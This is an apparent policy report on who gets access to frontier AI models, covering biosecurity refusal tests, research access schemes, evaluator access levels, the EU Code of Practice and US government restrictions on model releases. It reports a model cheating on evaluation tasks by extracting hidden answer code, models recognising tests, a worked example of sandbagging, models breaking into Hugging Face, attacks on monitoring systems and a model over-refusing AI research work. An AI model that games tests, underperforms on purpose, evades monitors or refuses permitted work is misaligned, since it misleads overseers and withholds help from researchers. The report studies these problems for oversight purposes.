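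The scores also changed quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the questions it should refuse had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter outside the model. GPT-5.5 had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. A regulator or customer who relied on a single test could soon have the wrong figure, which is why SecureBio runs a public tracker. The published results predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

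Two developers could use BioTIER to compare which questions their models answer for the same kind of user. But the headline refusal score applies only to public access. A model for verified scientists should refuse the 249 questions in the first set and answer the 149 in the second, so a perfect one would score 63% on refusals, less than GPT-5.5 scored in May. Developers would have to score the two sets separately to test a scientists' tier.

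A common test could also help with a problem that no developer can solve alone, which is that someone Anthropic turns away can often get an answer elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 by itself answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the public, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. The test records whether a model responds, not whether the response is correct or useful, so these answers may be worse. Strict refusals by the most capable models could still limit access to the most valuable help.

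Nearly all the models did badly on one subject, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret. It accounted for over 40% of the mistakes that the four best models made on questions they should refuse. A shared test can reveal such a gap, but developers who all adopted the same test could also end up with the same gaps. The questions do not cover long conversations, other languages or deliberate attempts to get round safeguards, and the experts had to judge where the boundaries lie. Several AI companies helped pay for the work but had no say in the questions or the analysis.

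BioTIER also leaves open who counts as a verified scientist. Marshall and colleagues recommend institutional oversight but warn that people share logins, that institutions supervise their staff to different standards, and that intent is harder to verify than identity.

### Restricting the data instead of the answers

A developer can also prevent a model from learning dangerous material, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for the Catastrophe Avoidance set. A proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels would make this more systematic by sorting pathogen data into five levels, according to how much each type could add to a model's dangerous capabilities if used for training. Each level has its own technical restrictions, and the proposal includes rules for dual-use data that does not exist yet.

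An international group of more than 100 scientists has called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

BioTIER's three sets concern what a finished model may tell a particular person, whereas the data levels concern which data a developer may use to build one, so the two don't correspond one to one. The data levels could therefore apply to open-weight models, whose users never have to log in. Removing a model's safeguards is also less useful to an attacker if the model never learned the material.

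However, the restrictions can't recall data that people have already copied. They could also hold back beneficial models, since a team designing vaccines may need some of the same data as a team designing weapons. Somebody would still have to decide which scientists may use the data, but there are probably fewer of them than chatbot users, which makes careful vetting more practical. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) addresses the specialised tools that scientists build from such data.

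### Getting an award and being allowed to use it

Many scientists want a good model they can afford and don't need looser safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* announced 10,000 one-year subscriptions, with standard ones free and larger ones at $15 a month. OpenAI offers free workspaces to university researchers. Lavinda examined whether schemes like these lead to research.

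The study started with 15 schemes and included the ten that offered suitable models or computing power, accepted academic or nonprofit researchers, published their terms and had a current or future application round. AI companies ran six of them, a US public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. Two separate AI-assisted readings coded the terms as they stood on 19 September 2026, using the same ten-part codebook. Where the readings disagreed, Lavinda reported both results:

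| Finding | Schemes out of ten |
|---|---:|
| States at least one condition of eligibility | 9 |
| Accepts only certain types of institution | 5 |
| Gives no duration for the access | 6 |
| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 |
| Does not assign liability | 5 or 7 |
| Shows no clear path from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 or 9 |

Both readings found only three hidden conditions of entry across all ten schemes, where Lavinda had expected many. The terms were usually clear about who could apply but much less clear about what happened after an award. The last row is the least certain because the two readings agreed on only five of the ten schemes. It also includes unclear cases, so it doesn't show that eight or nine schemes obstruct researchers.

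Lavinda, a chemist, met this difficulty after receiving a 25-seat workspace for a research team at a US university. The university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information, and received an automatic ticket. No further reply had come eighteen days later, or by the time the study came out.

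Lavinda calls the difference between being awarded access and having permission to use it the "authorization gap". The developer could already count 25 seats as awarded while the team still lacked permission to use them. Eighteen days is not long for a university review, however, and one case can't show how common such delays are. Lavinda suggests that schemes publish how many awards lead to use, how long that takes, whether the institution has approved the work, and whether it continues after, for example, 90 days. They should also specify who is responsible for people added later.

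Universities can help by publishing their own rules. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* guide tells staff that access lasts 12 months, they may invite up to four verified students or collaborators, and they should not enter protected health information. Lavinda had found nothing in OpenAI's public terms for the scheme about how long access lasts.

Similarly, OpenAI's approval of an organisation does not by itself give its users access to GPT-Rosalind. Before the organisation's own rules apply, an owner or administrator has to accept the terms and authorise activation, and may then have to switch the model on for each group of users. Approval of a university does not automatically cover all its departments and laboratories.

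### What an affiliation proves

A virologist who leaves a university to design vaccine software alone would probably struggle to qualify for the biology access schemes. Trusted Access for Biology Research requires an organisational affiliation. GPT-Rosalind accepts laboratories at US universities and organisations with business agreements. Anthropic describes the recipients of Mythos 5.2 as vetted organisations. Even for an ordinary free workspace, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires a recent publication and a current faculty or postdoctoral post at a degree-granting institution with a high level of research activity. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both accept individuals in their lowest tiers.

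The virologist could register a company, but one person can't easily provide anonymous channels for reporting misconduct or divide sensitive duties among staff. The virologist has the same skill and intentions as a year earlier at the university, but now nobody supervises the work and there is no safety officer for a developer to call.

That is a real loss and a reason for developers to be more careful, but it doesn't justify treating every independent researcher as a likely attacker. Someone who works only on a computer may also be less able to act on dangerous advice than someone with a laboratory. A university could sponsor the virologist as a visiting researcher and take responsibility for the access, though few would want the liability for someone they don't employ.

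An ill-intentioned scientist at a respected institute has a real passport, job and publication record, and knows how to describe a harmful project as ordinary research. The institute also supplies equipment and materials that an outsider would struggle to obtain. An affiliation may therefore make bad intentions less likely but more dangerous.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some requests came through a platform whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The case undermines the assumption that a genuine scientist at a genuine institution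 must be safe, though it doesn't prove that these scientists intended to build a weapon, and they apparently had not gone through a verification programme.

The institution itself may also misuse its access. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A laboratory in such a programme could still vouch for its staff, name an official to watch for insider threats and keep its accounts secure.

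*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes backing up an institution's word with two further protections. The proposal borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks check a customer's identity and then keep monitoring the account. A research institution would vouch for its users and accept responsibility for vetting them. Software would then screen the biological sequences a model generates, and another system would look for patterns of use that don't fit the declared research.

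Comparing scientists' requests with their declared projects would catch some people whom an identity check cannot. But research often changes direction, so an honest scientist may look suspicious after an unexpected result. A malicious scientist can also declare a project broad enough to cover almost anything. Developers could reduce both problems by asking for a specific project at the start and letting scientists update it as the work changes. If a vaccine team then began asking about an unrelated pathogen, the developer would have a reason to contact both the team and the person who oversees it.

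## What counts as sufficient access for independent evaluators

Vetted biologists and penetration testers mainly need a model that answers their questions. Independent evaluators often need more, because they have to check whether the developer has described the model correctly. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model itself, information about it, and time to test it. An evaluator who is short of any of these may miss a dangerous capability and report that the model doesn't have it. Evaluators may also overstate the danger if they can't repeat a test or learn how customers will use the model.

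### What evaluators test

Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities want to know how much a determined user could get out of a model. The public version is a poor guide, since a refusal can look like a lack of ability and rate limits can leave too few results for a firm conclusion. Evaluators therefore ask the developer to switch off the filters and provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also want to fine-tune the model, because a skilled attacker would if they could.

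Evaluators also study what a model tends to do unasked, such as deceiving its user or cheating at a task. For this they need the version that customers will get, because a helpful-only version is trained differently and may behave differently. The reasoning text is useful too, since it sometimes reveals what a model is about to do. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in. METR worries that further training could teach models to hide misbehaviour from monitors. It argues that ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

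To test safeguards, an evaluator needs access to the complete system with everything switched on, and then the ability to switch parts of it off. If a request for malware fails, the evaluator may not be able to tell from the output alone whether the model refused, one filter blocked the question or another blocked the answer, and each of these has its own weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores, design details and known weaknesses.

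### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, so that developers, evaluators and regulators can at least describe access arrangements in the same terms. Each level includes everything in the levels before it. In the table, the system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and log-probabilities express how likely the model is to choose each possible next word.

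| | Level 1: black-box | Level 2: grey-box | Level 3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can do | Query the model before release, read its reasoning, use helpful-only and partly trained versions, switch filters on and off | Fine-tune on any data, change how the model picks words, see log-probabilities and filter responses | Read and change internal states, use gradients, fine-tune towards any chosen goal, inspect the filters directly |
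| What the developer discloses | System prompt, available tools, dual-use subjects in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | Non-public settings and tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
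| What this makes possible | Finding obvious dangers | Drawing out hidden abilities, repeating tests for reliability, putting safeguards under real pressure | Looking for concealed abilities inside the model, checking the developer's reported results |
| When it may be suitable | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the results, or cases where technical tools can protect the developer's secrets |

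Level 1 includes more access than "black-box" suggests, and many evaluators have had less. A developer can choose different levels in different rows, but more access of one kind often doesn't make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only a week can't read thousands of pages of internal transcripts. If a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret cue sets off, evaluators may never find it through prompts alone, however much the developer discloses about the training data.

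Deeper access can save evaluators time. Log-probabilities, for example, can help when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model in a particular situation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of issuing a command that deletes a customer's files. An evaluator who runs the situation 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a deletion. That result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate. If customers then put the model in that situation a million times, it would delete files about 100 times.

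With log-probabilities, the evaluator could look up the chance of that command directly. This works best for a short output that the evaluator can specify beforehand. A harmful plan several pages long could take too many forms to list in advance, and if the model reasons before it acts, the probability of an action depends on that reasoning.

Deeper access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and might use activations and gradients to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 now, using controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and precautions common in other industries. For Level 3, they are more hopeful about tools that let an evaluator run an analysis without seeing the underlying data, but these are still slow and awkward to use with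 very large models.

### One evaluation at three levels

Suppose an evaluator sets up 40 practice networks to test whether a new model could break into a company's network without human help. The results below are invented.

At Level 1, the evaluator uses the helpful-only version with the filters off, and the model gets into 8 of the networks. Its reasoning shows that it often stops early, so the evaluator writes better instructions, and the model then gets into 12. The developer adds that its own tests found nothing worse. After 20 working days, the evaluator reports that the model succeeds 30% of the time, mostly on easy networks.

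At Level 2, the evaluator also fine-tunes the model on a few hundred solved exercises from other networks, and the score rises to 26. The model probably had a good part of the skill already, because so few examples would be unlikely to teach that much from nothing. The evaluator also learns from the developer's detailed methods that the developer's testers stopped each attempt after 100 steps, which is why their results looked so reassuring.

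At Level 3, the evaluator examines the model's internal activity and finds a pattern that appears when the model treats a task as a test. Suppressing that pattern, without fine-tuning the model, raises the score from 12 to 24. This is evidence that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

The Level 1 report would have described the tests accurately but understated the model's ability, because someone who could fine-tune it might have succeeded 65% of the time instead of 30%. Level 2 access would have corrected the figure without explaining it, since fine-tuning can either teach a skill or uncover one the model already had. The difference matters to the developer because stronger limits on fine-tuning might be enough if the model learned the skill, but if it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), its scores on every other safety test may also be too low.

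Real results would be messier, because suppressing an internal pattern can affect a model in several ways at once. Researchers have also developed these methods mostly on open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

Nor does better access rescue a test at which the model can cheat. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. How METR treated the cheating made an enormous difference:

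| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR had access to both a version of the model without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning, but it still did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It based its main finding, that the model was not far beyond its rivals, partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so an evaluator in that position still depends on the developer's information.

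### "Sufficient", "adequate" and "appropriate" in the EU's Code

The nearest thing to an official rule on evaluators' access is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary and offers developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for such models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce those rules from 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission notes that the code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

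*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign it to have qualified outsiders test a model before release. The developer must give these evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Depending on the test, this can include activations, gradients, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, as well as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. The evaluators also need enough computing power and engineering help. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

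After release, a signatory must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, to that version's reasoning where available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish the criteria it uses to select these evaluators.

The Decoder reported that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, by bodies such as the EU's AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The final text instead uses "adequate" in its passages about evaluators' access. The glossary defines neither term, so the change did little to clarify how much access is enough.

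The glossary defines "appropriate", which qualifies much of the list of access types, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means whatever developers of such models accept as the best methods at the time, so the companies being evaluated help to set the standard. If they all refused to share gradients, one of them could argue that best practice did not include sharing them, and an evaluator would struggle to prove that a test it never ran would have found something.

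Samwald and colleagues give signatories at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods. A developer could still claim that its case is an exception.

A signatory can also skip outside testing before release if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process. It can do the same if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations have both the necessary expertise and good enough security, so developers acting in good faith could use this second exception fairly often.

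Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the glossary: Level 1 to best practice, Level 2 to the state of the art and Level 3 to more innovative methods. This makes a vague term more concrete, but the match is loose. They derive "best practice" partly from what companies already do, yet their Level 1 gives evaluators 20 business days, when recent evaluators had often received about a week. Samwald and colleagues mention gradients and activations among the ordinary things an evaluator may need, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to them for Level 3. A regulator could reasonably decide that some tests already require Level 3 access. Charnock and colleagues accept that people will read the Code differently and warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

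Companies had pushed for looser terms. An earlier draft would have had developers give evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, and one objection was that this went far beyond the existing practice of admitting a few selected assessors under strict conditions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's internal safety work. This is hard to dispute, since employees know their systems far better than outsiders can, but it doesn't settle how much access outsiders should have.

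The Code has become a standard of comparison even for companies outside Europe. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared external testing at eight developers, including Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies, it also compared their practices with the Code's provisions.

### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, DeepSeek had no involvement in METR's evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, published in February and March 2025. DeepSeek had released the weights of both models, so METR needed no permission to test them or publish the results, but it had only the information DeepSeek had made public.

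That year, Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 before release, and a similar time with Sonnet 4.5. This is a quarter of the time in the Code's example. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators can use existing tests to find obvious problems in a week, but usually can't design new tests or repeat those that fail. Also that year, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could not check this without seeing those results, though a company would take a risk by making a false statement.

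In 2026 some evaluators got deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test the most capable models they were using internally and see the models' unedited reasoning. METR had about 20 working days, from 16 February to 16 March, to cover all four companies. It studied whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm, which evaluators could discover too late if they waited to test a model until its public release.

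Sometimes evaluators inspect documents and defences instead of a model. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's review (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines Anthropic's case about AI that automates research, records that the company supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) nevertheless reported publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see, so METR could have said little about it without this access.

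Anthropic also had a METR employee spend three weeks attacking part of the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI later arranged a similar exercise with one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR reports in its list of projects that the testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

Evaluators may have to accept restrictions in return for access, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, the version without safeguards, the unedited reasoning, a technical guide and answers to a questionnaire on risk, which amounts to much of Level 1. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public report.

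METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its evaluation only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of that check. However, METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had more freedom with the Frontier Risk Report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

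Under the Code, an independent evaluator must be free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations". If the developer has the right to approve publication, the evaluator can still reach its own conclusions, but the developer can keep them from the public. A cautious developer would specify in the contract that it can block publication only of trade secrets and dangerous details.

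Money raises a similar problem. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free access and computing credits, which it also uses for research. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably afford ordinary access, but it can't buy access to unreleased models. After METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, critics objected that investigators could hardly be independent of a company whose goodwill they needed for the next case. METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that an evaluator in this position can still be frank, but it doesn't show how often evaluators hold back.

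METR wants much more access after an incident than before an ordinary release. According to The Decoder, METR's requirements include allowing investigators to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Even Level 3 does not include interviews. Investigators would also ask whether a particular training run had rewarded the misbehaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

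### Studying a model and using one

An outside researcher may want access to a model to study it, or to use it as an assistant while studying something else. These uses can require different kinds of access. A team investigating how small open-weight models store facts doesn't need access to a frontier model's internals, but would benefit from using the best available model to write code. A team studying deception in a frontier model needs to fine-tune that model and inspect its internal states, though it could write its code with an older model.

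The verification schemes for cybersecurity and biology do little to help either team. In the summer of 2026, some researchers reported that Fable 5 refused to help with training or unusual model designs, even for very small models. Others did similar work with it for hours without trouble. At the time, researchers discussing the problem knew of no scheme for relaxing safeguards on AI research.

Some people who work on AI safety now argue for "model access parity", meaning that outside safety researchers and auditors should have access to the same models as developers' own staff, at about the same time. They fear the gap between the two groups will widen. A developer might use its strongest model internally for months before release, or never release it. Outsiders may also face filters, prices and usage limits that employees don't, and may be unable to fine-tune a model for their work.

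The delay in outside access does more harm as models speed up research. If the internal model lets one person do the work of six and the public model lets one person do the work of two, ten outsiders get about as much done as three employees. The employees will also be writing the safety arguments that outsiders are supposed to check, probably with the stronger model's help. This is a good reason to give auditors the same model that employees use. The case is weaker for researchers whose work doesn't depend on the newest model, and giving it to all researchers wouldn't fix a general shortage of good ones.

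Security is the most serious objection. Every additional user adds an account that could be stolen and a person who might misuse the model or reveal its secrets. Supporters reply that the added risk is small if there are few outsiders. If 1,000 outsiders joined 5,000 employees, and each person was equally likely to cause a leak, the expected number of leaks would rise by a fifth. Outsiders may be more likely to cause one, since a university group rarely has a technology company's defences. But developers will increasingly need systems that are safe even when an employee is dishonest, and such systems would also make it safer to admit outsiders.

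METR's experience partly supports both sides. Attackers stole one of its keys for publicly available models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, and has them refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026). A specialist organisation with tens of millions of dollars can afford such precautions, but a professor with two students probably can't.

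Parity would also be expensive. The strongest models need a lot of computing power, and developers can't sell or use whatever they give to outsiders. Supporters suggest that developers charge outsiders only what the computing costs, with philanthropists paying much of it. Equal access on those terms seems manageable for three to five organisations, but with dozens, the developer would have far more people to vet and monitor, and someone would have to decide which research should get the computing power.

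Developers can avoid part of the security problem by bringing outsiders in, as Anthropic has done with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. This suits an audit well, because the model and its secrets stay on the company's systems. It is less suitable for a laboratory that wants to pursue its own questions for years, possibly including some that the company doesn't want studied.

### Protection for testers who act in good faith

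Evaluators with a contract have the developer's permission, but many other people test models through ordinary accounts. A good test of a safeguard looks the same as an attempt to get around it, so someone who tries to extract instructions for malware as a test could lose their account. They may also have broken the terms of use, which could give the developer grounds to sue.

In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed a "safe harbour" for independent evaluators. Developers would promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith and reporting problems responsibly. The idea comes from software security, where many companies make similar promises to people who look for flaws.

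The Code turned part of the proposal into a commitment for developers that sign it. Signatories may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for reporting weaknesses. That procedure can delay publication for at most 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

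This protects testers better than a company's discretion does, but it has gaps. The promise appears among the rules for evaluators whom developers select from applicants, so it may not cover someone who opened an account without applying. It also doesn't bind companies that haven't signed. And an automatic filter can't distinguish protected testers from other users, so a developer would have to register testers in advance or restore their accounts quickly after a mistake.

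The tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI show that developers will authorise attacks on their own systems when they choose the attackers. Those testers hardly needed a safe harbour. An uninvited researcher who asks a model about pathogens to see whether it refuses is in a weaker position, because the developer could decide that the questions endangered public safety. Unless a court or regulator steps in, the developer makes that decision about research that exposed a failure in its own safeguards.

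## What governments may see, and whom they may shut out

Independent evaluators see what a developer agrees to show them. Governments can ask to see more, and some can require it. A government may test a model to find out how dangerous it is. It may also get the model earlier than other customers, or with fewer restrictions, and use it for its own work. And it may decide who else can use the model.

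These roles conflict. A developer has good reason to show a tester its model's worst weaknesses, but less reason if the tester's colleagues can take the model off the market. A government that has quarrelled with a supplier may also be a poor judge of that supplier's next product.

In 2026 the US government played all three roles towards Anthropic. It helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to RUSI, the Pentagon had fallen out with the company over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had designated it a "supply chain risk". Then the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5.

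### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), ten days before Commerce acted. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

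The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

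In the order, the government's window of up to 30 days comes before the developer's partners get the model, and there is no limit on how long the public then waits. Most accounts instead describe a review of up to 30 days before release. A developer could comply by giving the government 30 days and its partners another 60, in which case the public would get the model after three months. An earlier draft gave the government alone a 90-day window, according to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare.

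The threshold covers only cyber skills, so it would apparently not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens, although mistakes in biology are harder to reverse.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use that section to impose one, but they keep the powers they already have under other laws. A developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

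The order also tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations are the least likely to pass a developer's checks without help.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched the two models on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a directive to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It switched both models off for every customer the same day.

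The directive did not order a complete shutdown. But US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so an American company with one Canadian engineer on its account could have put Anthropic in breach. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and presumably could not check all their nationalities overnight. The vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 also employ foreigners.

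The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, this apparently came from a report by Amazon. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

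An anonymous source gave another explanation, saying that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. A way round the safeguards could justify some restriction on Fable 5, which the public could use, and stolen access could justify some on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. But there is too little public evidence for either explanation for an outsider to judge whether the government needed to restrict both models.

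US officials worried more generally that foreign militaries and intelligence services could exploit the software flaws that such models find, according to the German broadcaster DW. That is a reason to act on early signs, since a stolen list of flaws remains useful after the model is withdrawn. Anthropic replied that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such tricks, and that if a narrow trick were enough to justify a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, but it also wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

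Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that a licence was "no longer required" to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

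In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, deal with them proactively and cooperate with the government, according to Lutnick's letter as reported by DW. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (quoted in Bove, 2026). "Alignment" here could mean better safeguards or something more political.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

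While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration reportedly approved customers one by one and believed a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies spot threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. This account comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which found no published criteria for choosing the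 customers.

In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it did not want the kind of government access process it was going through to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI nevertheless presented its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, which followed the next day. But a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

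### What is known about the August framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies agreed to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it.

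Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who described those meetings to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state of the art" capabilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. Several offices take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant to customers but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

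During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited" from accessing them. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework also covers use inside the company, which matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before anyone outside had access to them. The word could also refer to government employees, since the order called for precautions against insiders when the government has access.

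The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. It therefore doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry the US government, though a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over their developers anyway. Some American companies that publish weights are unhappy because they fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

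The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the text in August and sued for it on 1 September. Later that month the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of them (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive branch is choosing which customers get a technology of great economic and political importance without oversight from Congress or the public.

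The refusal itself revealed something, because the government had to list what it was withholding:

| Records withheld | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Main grounds given |
|---|---:|---|---|
| The framework, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
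| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners had clearance | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, commercial secrets |

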